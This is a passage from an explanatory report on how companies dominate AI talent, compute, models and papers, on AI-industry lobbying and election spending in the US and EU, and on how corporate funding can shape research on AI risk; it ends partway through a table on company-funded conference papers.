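# Industry dominance of AI research and what it implies for claims about AI risk

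## How much of AI research companies control

Universities and companies have both done research on artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. The companies' share has grown since deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, became the field's leading technique. *Industry dominance* means that companies hold a large share of what AI research needs (skilled people, data and compute) or produces (models, papers and benchmark records). *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The companies' share matters because of a dispute about how dangerous AI is. Some researchers hold that advanced AI carries an *extinction risk*, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. Companies that sell AI have a financial interest in whether lawmakers and the public believe this. Some critics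 accuse them of understating the risk, and others of exaggerating it. If the same companies also employ most of the experts and own most of the computers, outsiders have few independent ways to find out who is right.

### The 2023 measurements

The usual source for the company share is *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a three-page policy article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, published in *Science* in 2023. It uses existing records, such as surveys of doctoral graduates, conference papers and benchmark rankings, to track industry's share over time, with further data in a supplement. It also separates the inputs to research from its outputs, which is useful because a company can hire many researchers and buy a lot of hardware but publish very little.

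To measure talent, they used the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, in which North American computing departments report where their new PhDs went. The share of new PhDs specialising in AI who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, their follow-up for the Brookings Institution, reports that life-science companies recruited roughly 30% to 40% of new PhDs in their field over the same period. The survey records only first jobs, and it counts a job at a bank the same as a job at Google. It also depends on departments replying, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the average response rate at 73% for US institutions.

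Companies' hiring of AI faculty from US universities also rose eightfold from 2006, far faster than computer science faculty grew overall. This series is an index with 2006 as its base, so it shows how fast hiring grew but not how many professors companies hired. A rise from five professors to forty would look the same as a rise from fifty to four hundred.

Compute is hard to observe from outside a company. A model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values set during training, is a rough proxy because a bigger model needs more arithmetic for each training example. Among models tested on ImageNet, a standard benchmark for image recognition, those from industry were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. But parameter count doesn't reflect how many examples the developer runs through the model, which also affects compute, and a few very large models can greatly raise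 an average taken in one branch of AI. Canadian data show the academic shortage more directly. Academic demand for graphics chips on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it.

For data, the remaining input, the article gives the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, but it gives no time series.

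The paper attributes all this to a difference in spending. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion and the European Commission planned to spend $1.2 billion. This comparison exaggerates a real gap, because it sets companies worldwide against only two public budgets. The paper also cites an estimate for the European Union alone, which attributes 67% of AI investment to the private sector and 33% to the public sector.

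The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. A paper by eight university researchers and one Google employee counts in full under this definition, but other definitions gave much the same result.

Industry's share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, as a three-year rolling average. The study uses model size as a proxy for capability. This is awkward because it also uses size as a proxy for compute, so ranking models by size comes close to measuring the same thing twice.

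Benchmark results come closer to measuring who does the best work. Across 20 benchmarks, in areas from translation to robotics, industry had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. In sentiment analysis, judging the emotional tone of a text, universities led 77% of the time until 2017 and have not led on their own since 2020. These figures credit joint work with universities to industry, and they count a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a large one.

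### Where the same measures stand now

Most of these series have a newer counterpart, though seldom an identical one. Many of the new figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For models, it relies on a list of "notable" systems kept by the research group Epoch AI, which picks them by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, so the list doesn't include every model. For compute, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 machines and classified each by owner.

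| Measure | 2023 article in *Science* | Newest counterpart | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking industry jobs | 21% (2004), almost 70% (2020) | 65% (2024), Stanford HAI | Same survey |
| AI professors hired by industry | Eightfold rise from 2006 | None on the same basis | |
| Compute | Industry image models 29 times larger than academic ones (2021) | Companies own about 80% of AI supercomputer performance (2025), Pilz and colleagues | Ownership of machines instead of model size |
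| Papers | 22% (2000), 38% (2020) with an industry co-author | Industry share 11.5% (2024), Stanford HAI | All AI publications instead of leading conferences |
| Models | 11% (2010), 96% (2021) of the largest | 87 of 95, or 92%, of notable models (2025), Stanford HAI | Hand-picked list instead of the ten largest |
| Benchmarks led by industry, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017), 91% (since 2020) | 90% (2022), Brookings | Single year instead of a period |

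Companies' share of notable AI models has hardly changed. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, five came from joint work and two came from other organizations. A few companies made many of the models, with 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba.

The 29-fold gap in model size can't be updated for the leading systems, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their largest models. Parameter count has also become a worse proxy for training compute, which kept rising over the past three years while reported counts stayed near one trillion. Stanford HAI also points to OLMo 3.1 Think, an openly documented model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, and calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. "Comparable" overstates the similarity on the mathematics contest charted in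 the report, where OLMo 3 scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%, but that gap is still much smaller than the difference in size.

Industry accounts for a much smaller share of papers than of models. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. The industry figure is not directly comparable with the older 38%, which covers a small set of selective conferences and counts any paper with at least one industry author. The newer figure covers some 258,000 publications of every grade, excluding those with no known affiliation. In the United States, industry's share is about a quarter.

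Stanford HAI lists the 100 most cited AI publications of each year, and attributes 17 of them to industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Industry's share of notable models kept growing over the same years. Either company research lost influence or companies stopped publishing the influential part of it.

Some of the fall may reflect how the report classifies papers. It counts papers that companies wrote with universities separately from "industry" papers, and Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 in 2024, one more than the "industry" total. Citations to recent papers are also still coming in, so the ranking will shift. The rest of the fall fits secrecy better than a decline in company research. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and only four with open-source code, whereas the two groups were about equal in 2020. Nearly half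 of the 2025 models were available through an interface that lets outsiders send queries and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. Companies that guard their methods this closely probably also hold back papers that would explain them, but this inference is hard to test because there is no register of unpublished papers. Stanford HAI notes that withheld code makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results and validate safety claims, and the dispute over AI risk depends on such claims.

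### New PhDs and the "brain drain"

Talent is the one input where the trend seems to have reversed. According to the education chapter of the same report, 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, 278 in 2023 and 288 in 2024. The total entering industry, academia or government grew by 22%, from 362 to 388 and then to 442. Industry's share therefore fell from 77% in 2022 to 72% in 2023 and 65% in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the annual number entering academia rose by 66, compared with eight for industry and six for government.

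The chapter's opening summary wrongly describes the *share* going to industry as flat, although the body of the chapter reports a fall from 77% to 65%. A chart in the chapter gives 62.75% for 2024 because it uses a wider base, which includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other kind of work. There must have been about 17 of them, since 288 is 62.75% of 459. Comparing 62.75% with the 77% for 2022 mixes the two bases and overstates the fall by more than two points.

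Stanford HAI sees the decline as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. A cautious reader might be slower to drop that idea, because the counts behind the shares support it over a longer period.

In 2020, the last year covered by the *Science* article, 153 of 219 new AI PhDs (the article's "almost 70%") went to industry. By 2024 the share was five percentage points lower, but the number going to industry each year had nearly doubled.

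The reversal may also be over. The newest Taulbee Survey from the Computing Research Association (CRA) covers all computing PhDs, not only those in AI. Among US-awarded PhDs with a known first job, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. The trend is based on the same 63 departments each year. In the full 2025 sample, the type of employment is unknown for 578 of 2,093 graduates, more than a quarter, so a change of a few percentage points deserves some caution.

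Some researchers start at a university and move to industry later. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, traced these moves through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers. They found a marked shift to industry over the past decade, especially to the major technology firms. Young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to move. The data covered 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021, according to a literature review, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). A 2021 study, summarised in *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025), found that 8% of more than 60,000 computer science researchers had moved from academia to industry. That share is small, but the concern is about which researchers leave.

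After the move, these researchers' papers drew fewer citations and scored lower on novelty and on "disruption", a measure of whether later authors cite a paper in place of the work it built on. This may be because companies assign good scientists to duller problems, or because they keep the good results in-house and only the published work is duller. Publication data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

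Money is the obvious reason researchers move from universities to companies. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* dates the reorganisation of the field from the day a professor sold a startup from his academic lab to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students. Pay offers have risen since then. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Schneier cites a reported offer from Meta to a single researcher of $250 million over four years.

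### Who owns the machines and who uses them

Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. In June 2023 the leading machine was still Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, with computing power equivalent to about 14,600 Nvidia H100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

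The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It probably understates companies' share, because governments are more open about their supercomputers than companies are.

Epoch AI estimates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owners don't use all of this compute themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. The owners also use chips to rank adverts, recommend posts and serve other cloud customers, which can include universities.

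Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers actually used in December 2025. Its central estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. The estimates are uncertain (DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million), but Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. These developers also use some of their compute for purposes other than research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and answering users' requests. The 71% figure is therefore a good guide to who could cut off access to compute, but it is a poor measure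 of how much research companies do with it.

### What the authors asked for

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wrote that policy should aim for enough capacity outside industry to audit or monitor company models, or to build alternatives in the public interest. They did not think it should aim for any particular academic share of research.

They think this capacity matters more in AI than in other fields, because AI lacks the usual division of labour in which universities do the basic research and companies apply it. In 2017, researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. This was an advance in basic research, and companies put it into products almost at once. A university that cannot afford to work with large models therefore loses access to some of the basic science too.

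The Brookings follow-up proposed public computing and datasets, extra funding to keep leading researchers in universities, and easier immigration for AI specialists. It described the $2.6 billion over six years for a planned US National AI Research Resource as modest compared with industry spending. Universities write 68% of publications, but by the follow-up's standard that offers little reassurance, because an auditor needs access to the models and the compute to test them.

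The *Science* article discusses biased face recognition, toxic text, job losses, inequality and the neglect of unprofitable research, but not extinction risk. Its figures are relevant to the question of who can check a claim about catastrophic danger. They are not evidence for or against the claim, and they do not show whether company money changes what researchers say about it.

The authors also have company funders. Their project at MIT, FutureTech, discloses grants from Microsoft, IBM, Accenture and the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures, among others, and they report no other support for the Brookings article from any interested party. Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted a warning about corporate concentration. The remedy is easier for such a funder to accept, since Microsoft and IBM both sell cloud computing and, as the authors note, industry has supported more public investment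 in AI.

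## Lobbying by AI companies in Washington and Brussels

Companies and their critics both support public computing for researchers, but they agree much less on government proposals to regulate AI models, and companies pay lobbyists to argue their side. The United States and the European Union publish lobbying records, so outsiders can track some of this spending, though they can rarely tell how much of it a company spent on lobbying about AI.

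### What a US filing records

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbyists report to Congress every quarter. A lobbying firm files one report per client, stating its income from that client. A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses, including payments to outside firms. Each report lists the lobbyists and the subjects they raised. Filers pick the subjects from a fixed list of broad categories, such as taxes, trade or defence, and add details in their own words. AI is not one of the categories, so anyone counting AI lobbying has to search those descriptions for keywords.

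Filers don't have to break down their lobbying spending by subject. If a retailer lobbies on postal rates, drones and AI, its report gives a single sum for all three, so a total for "organisations that lobbied on AI" includes its spending on postal rates and drones. Much influence also falls outside the law's definition of lobbying, including advertising, grants to think tanks, and advice from consultants who never contact an official. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, an AI defence company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on its messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses the fees.

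### How much AI lobbying there is in Washington

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles records of political money, counts the organisations that lobby on AI. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives its count for 2023 as 460, up by more than 190%, which puts 2022 at about 158. A later version, in Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), has 458 for 2023 and 648 for 2024. Tech Edition calls this a rise of 141%, but it is a rise of 41%. (648 is 141% *of* 458.)

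Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) made a second count for the campaign group Public Citizen in *Generative Influence*. They searched House filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms.

| Year | Organisations, OpenSecrets | Organisations, Tanglis and O'Grady | Lobbyists, Tanglis and O'Grady | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
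| 2022 | about 158 | 304 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 458 | 594 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 821 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | | 1,024 | 3,570 | 26% |

Both counts rose sharply in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, with the number of organisations nearly tripling in OpenSecrets's count and nearly doubling in Public Citizen's. Public Citizen's wider search probably explains most of the difference, since it includes lobbying on self-driving cars, which began well before 2022 and raises the starting point. The trend in 2025 is less clear. The *Financial Times* counted more than 500 organisations in the first half of the year, level with 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, while Public Citizen reported growth of 25% over the whole year.

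The 26% figure includes every lobbyist with at least one filing that mentions AI during the year, even if they spent the rest of the year on farm subsidies. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so more than half of the increase must have come from existing lobbying jobs that took on AI as a subject. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) that people who already lobbied on technology had probably rebranded themselves as AI lobbyists.

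Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but a count of lobbyists cannot establish that. Public Citizen also has its own position on regulation. In its *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, O'Grady urges Congress to reject any blanket override of state AI laws. Many corporate clients also want more restrictions on AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbies to protect copyright from AI developers, paid lobbyists over $1 million in 2025, and the songwriters' society ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

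Bloomberg Government adds up what lobbying firms earned from clients whose filings mention AI or any of a long list of other terms, including robotics, "big data" and smart glasses. The total for 2025 was almost $130 million, with a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. This is consistent with its earlier figure of almost $92 million for the first three quarters.

*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, also from a Bloomberg Government analysis, and calls it a 36% rise on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million reported as a record at the end of that year. Bloomberg Government must have changed its method or its data between the two analyses. The 36% rise may well be sound if both of its quarters were measured on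 the same basis, but the apparent rise of more than 40% between the end of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 may never have happened.

These sums also leave out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying, a large omission for the biggest developers. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) puts their total lobbying at $1.6 million and $1 million, respectively. The Bloomberg Government total therefore excludes about two-thirds of each company's spending.

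Companies' own filings are the best guide to what each one spends. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose to $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's to $1.2 million. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it spent $3.1 million (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, increased its spending earlier, from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025 (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, 2026). The $1.25 million it spent in the second quarter of 2026 is close to its quarterly average for 2025.

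Meta still spends far more than any of them, but its total has hardly grown. It reported $5.8 million for the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million for the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), with a peak of $7.1 million in between. Meta also lobbies on privacy, online safety and digital taxes, so these totals don't show how much, if at all, its lobbying has shifted towards AI.

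Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. The 23% increase implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' filings for that quarter total $4.4 million. The watchdog may have double-counted some spending by adding outside firms' reports to company totals that already include those fees. Its growth rates are safer to use than its dollar amounts.

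Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, but during that period the Trump administration was moving to designate it a national security threat. Anthropic probably increased its lobbying partly to defend itself, and one of the firms it hired had ties to Trump.

### What the EU register records

Organisations in the EU Transparency Register declare once a year what they spend on lobbying EU institutions, usually as a range. The register's staff check only some of these figures. As in Washington, each organisation declares one sum for all the subjects it lobbies on.

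Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence on lawmaking, add up these declarations for the digital industry. They use the public register and documents that EU institutions publish or release on request. Their totals are €97 million for 2021, €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025. The total rose by 56% over the four years, but the number of organisations counted also grew, from 612 to 733, so average spending per organisation rose by about 30%.

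The totals cover the industry's lobbying on all EU law, including competition, data protection and the policing of online content. They are an upper limit on what these organisations declared for AI lobbying, and the actual figure is probably much lower. Better evidence on AI comes from the position papers and meeting notes that the two groups and some journalists have obtained. These show what a company wanted, so a reader can compare its request with the law.

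### Keeping general-purpose AI out of the high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. Its heaviest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, for which providers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. This scheme is hard to apply to *general-purpose AI*, the Act's term for models that can serve many purposes. In 2022 EU governments debated whether the maker of such a model should have to meet the high-risk duties if a customer might put it to a high-risk use.

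Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against applying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to general-purpose models. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory published in February 2023 show the main argument, which was that responsibility should fall on the business that builds a product such as a hiring tool on top of a model, because that business knows how people will use the product and the model's maker does not. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo published in *TIME* a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but granted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways.

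The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, met the companies' request that a general-purpose model not be treated as high-risk merely because someone could use it that way. But it requires all makers of these models to adopt a copyright policy and, with some exemptions for open-source releases, to document their models. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace binding duties on model makers with codes of conduct, a position close to that of the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

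Perrigo found that some of OpenAI's suggestions matched later changes to the text. This is stronger evidence of influence than a spending total, but it does not establish that OpenAI caused the changes, since other companies and several governments wanted similar ones. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers and that it supported the aim of safe AI. In its paper, OpenAI attributed the danger to particular uses and described its own precautions. It did not deny that advanced AI could pose severe risks, and eight months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

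### The Code of Practice

The Act left the details of the model makers' duties to a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that model makers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. The European Commission, which ran the process, had a clear reason to consult the companies separately, since the code covered their duties.

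The companies objected mostly to cost and legal scope. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements unworkable, and other developers resisted compulsory testing by outsiders. The drafters made some concessions. In the third draft, they moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list. The final code requires outside testing but allows exceptions.

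Signatories must still assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Assessing loss of control, the most speculative of these risks and the closest to extinction risk, therefore remained compulsory, while a familiar risk no longer had to be assessed. The campaigners showed that companies had better access, but it is again an inference that this access produced the changes.

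OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign because, according to Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

### The Digital Omnibus

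In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that the rules were complex and overlapping, and that Europe would fall behind. A Commission spokesman rejected any pause within days, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

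The amended law has been in force since July 2026. It postpones the duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies therefore got delays of 16 and 12 months instead of 24. The omnibus did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which had already begun in August 2025.

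The timing makes influence plausible, especially as the Commission changed its position within five months. But the Commission said the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, which would be a reason for the change even without lobbying. Some governments and the Trump administration also wanted lighter rules. The firms that gain most build or sell high-risk systems, and they are a much wider group than the developers of the largest models. They based their case on cost and competitiveness. Whether such requests amount to regulatory capture is a separate question, but the published papers in these three disputes concerned who should bear which duty and when, and did not address whether severe risks exist.

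### Money in the 2026 US elections

In the United States, the industry has mainly asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to state laws as a patchwork. In 2025 Trump's allies in Congress attached a ten-year block on enforcing state AI laws to a tax and spending bill, but removed it when Republican senators objected. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. As Bloomberg Government points out, only Congress can make the policy last, which gave the industry a reason to care who won seats in November 2026.

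Most of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given by late September to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. The centre, which wants tighter rules on election money, compares this to the cryptocurrency industry's spending against regulation. The total is much larger than a year of the companies' reported lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), for example, found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in the first half of 2026.

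The $180 million includes money from opposing sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Opponents of state rules seem to have much more to spend, but Anthropic's gift shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Meta has set aside a further $65 million for state races.

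Such spending can also backfire. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of hostility to the industry among voters of both parties.

Advocates of AI safety have rich donors too. Public First set out to raise about $50 million for the midterms, less than half of what Leading the Future raised in 2025 alone. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted hundreds of millions of dollars for work on AI risk, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of those grants pay for research and training, so they are not directly comparable to super PAC spending. This money is also partly connected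 to the industry's. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in it as well.

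## Whether company ties change what researchers study and say about risk

Companies can influence lawmakers directly, through lobbyists and super PACs, and indirectly, through the research that lawmakers and journalists rely on to judge how dangerous a product is. Companies employ many of the leading AI researchers and fund some of the others, so the companies' interests could affect the evidence on AI risk even if every researcher is honest.

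### How money can shape evidence without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can bias the evidence without anyone falsifying data. It covers digital technology in general, and most of its cases come from social media.

The simplest way for a company to change what its researchers say about risk is to withhold their results. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather some sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletion of data would have been to protect children's privacy. The closest case in AI is Timnit Gebru's. She lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large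 language models, though Google said she had resigned. Her case is better evidence of pressure on an author than of a withheld result, since the paper was still published.

A company can also publish only its good results. Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts during the protests of 2020. Hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms in that period, so some of the decline would probably have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper on a measure that failed. They suspect that the company had tried other measures, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check.

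Study design gives researchers more room for choice. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) when they tested whether Facebook improved users' well-being. A team of Meta staff and academics was stricter when it studied possible harms around the 2020 US election. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After correcting for having tested many outcomes, the team got a p-value of 0.076 and reported no significant effect, though that value would have passed the threshold used for well-being. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the lenient test of benefits is the less trustworthy of the two.

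*Selection by funding* means shifting a field by funding researchers whose honest views already suit the funder. The funder doesn't need to interfere with their work. The extra money helps them publish more and win promotion, and eventually they review other people's papers. Drug companies did this in heart research by backing scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. These studies may be sound, but they direct attention to users' behaviour and away from platform design.

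Finally, a company can restrict what outsiders see. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to study its platforms, and X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets. The concern may be sincere, but the same control would let a company hold back an embarrassing safety result.

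The social media cases apply only partly to AI. Outsiders can't rerun Facebook's news feed, but they can ask a released chatbot their own questions and publish the answers. They still can't see how millions of people use the chatbot or which failures its developer has recorded.

### What companies choose to study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 383 came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 795 from six US universities. An AI model sorted the papers into eight categories by title and abstract. For most comparisons, the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

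Companies increasingly focused their research on testing and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They paid less attention to problems that appear after release, and left research on one of these problems, bias against particular groups, almost entirely to universities.

The researchers also searched for keywords on high-stakes uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The gap is small and varies by subject. Companies published eight papers on misinformation and universities published 53, but on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, companies published 24 and universities 28. Since universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy made up about twice as large a share of company papers. Companies have a commercial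 reason to study wrong answers, which drive customers away.

These figures show companies moving from one kind of risk to another rather than away from risk altogether. Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Alignment is also the field most concerned with extinction risk. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment and testing research to the philosophy of existential risk (extinction and comparable catastrophes), which they complain puts speculative future dangers ahead of present ones. It would be odd for companies to favour alignment if their money discouraged researchers from studying extinction risk.

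However, the alignment category includes both research on deception and power-seeking by AI systems and work to make them more helpful, which improves the product. The number of alignment papers therefore overstates how much companies study extinction risk. The study also counts papers by topic, not by conclusion, so a company that published its successful fixes and hid its alarming results would look just as committed to alignment as one that published both. Companies do publish some unflattering findings. Anthropic, for example, has documented the use of its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns.

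Companies neglected social and ethical questions before chatbots became popular, too. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) compares about 680,000 papers by firms with at least one AI patent with 5.3 million by 100 leading US universities, all from 2010 to 2022. Only 34.5% of the firms that published AI research had published "responsible AI" research, which covers the ethical, social and legal sides of the technology. Leading AI firms produced less of it than leading universities did, though a few firms matched elite universities. Company papers also covered fewer topics, with less on moral and environmental concerns, and company patents rarely cited responsible-AI research.

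In the 34.5% figure, a firm with one AI paper counts as much as Google, so the figure is a poor guide to the largest developers. Ahmed and colleagues name Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that do substantial work in this area. The examples they give mostly concern training methods, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and frameworks for managing severe risks, which fits the later pattern of companies favouring technical safety over social harms.

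### Papers that companies pay for

Companies also fund researchers they don't employ. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded the research. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Their main comparisons cover 2018 to 2022.

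| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | "Highly cited" papers | Average age of works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
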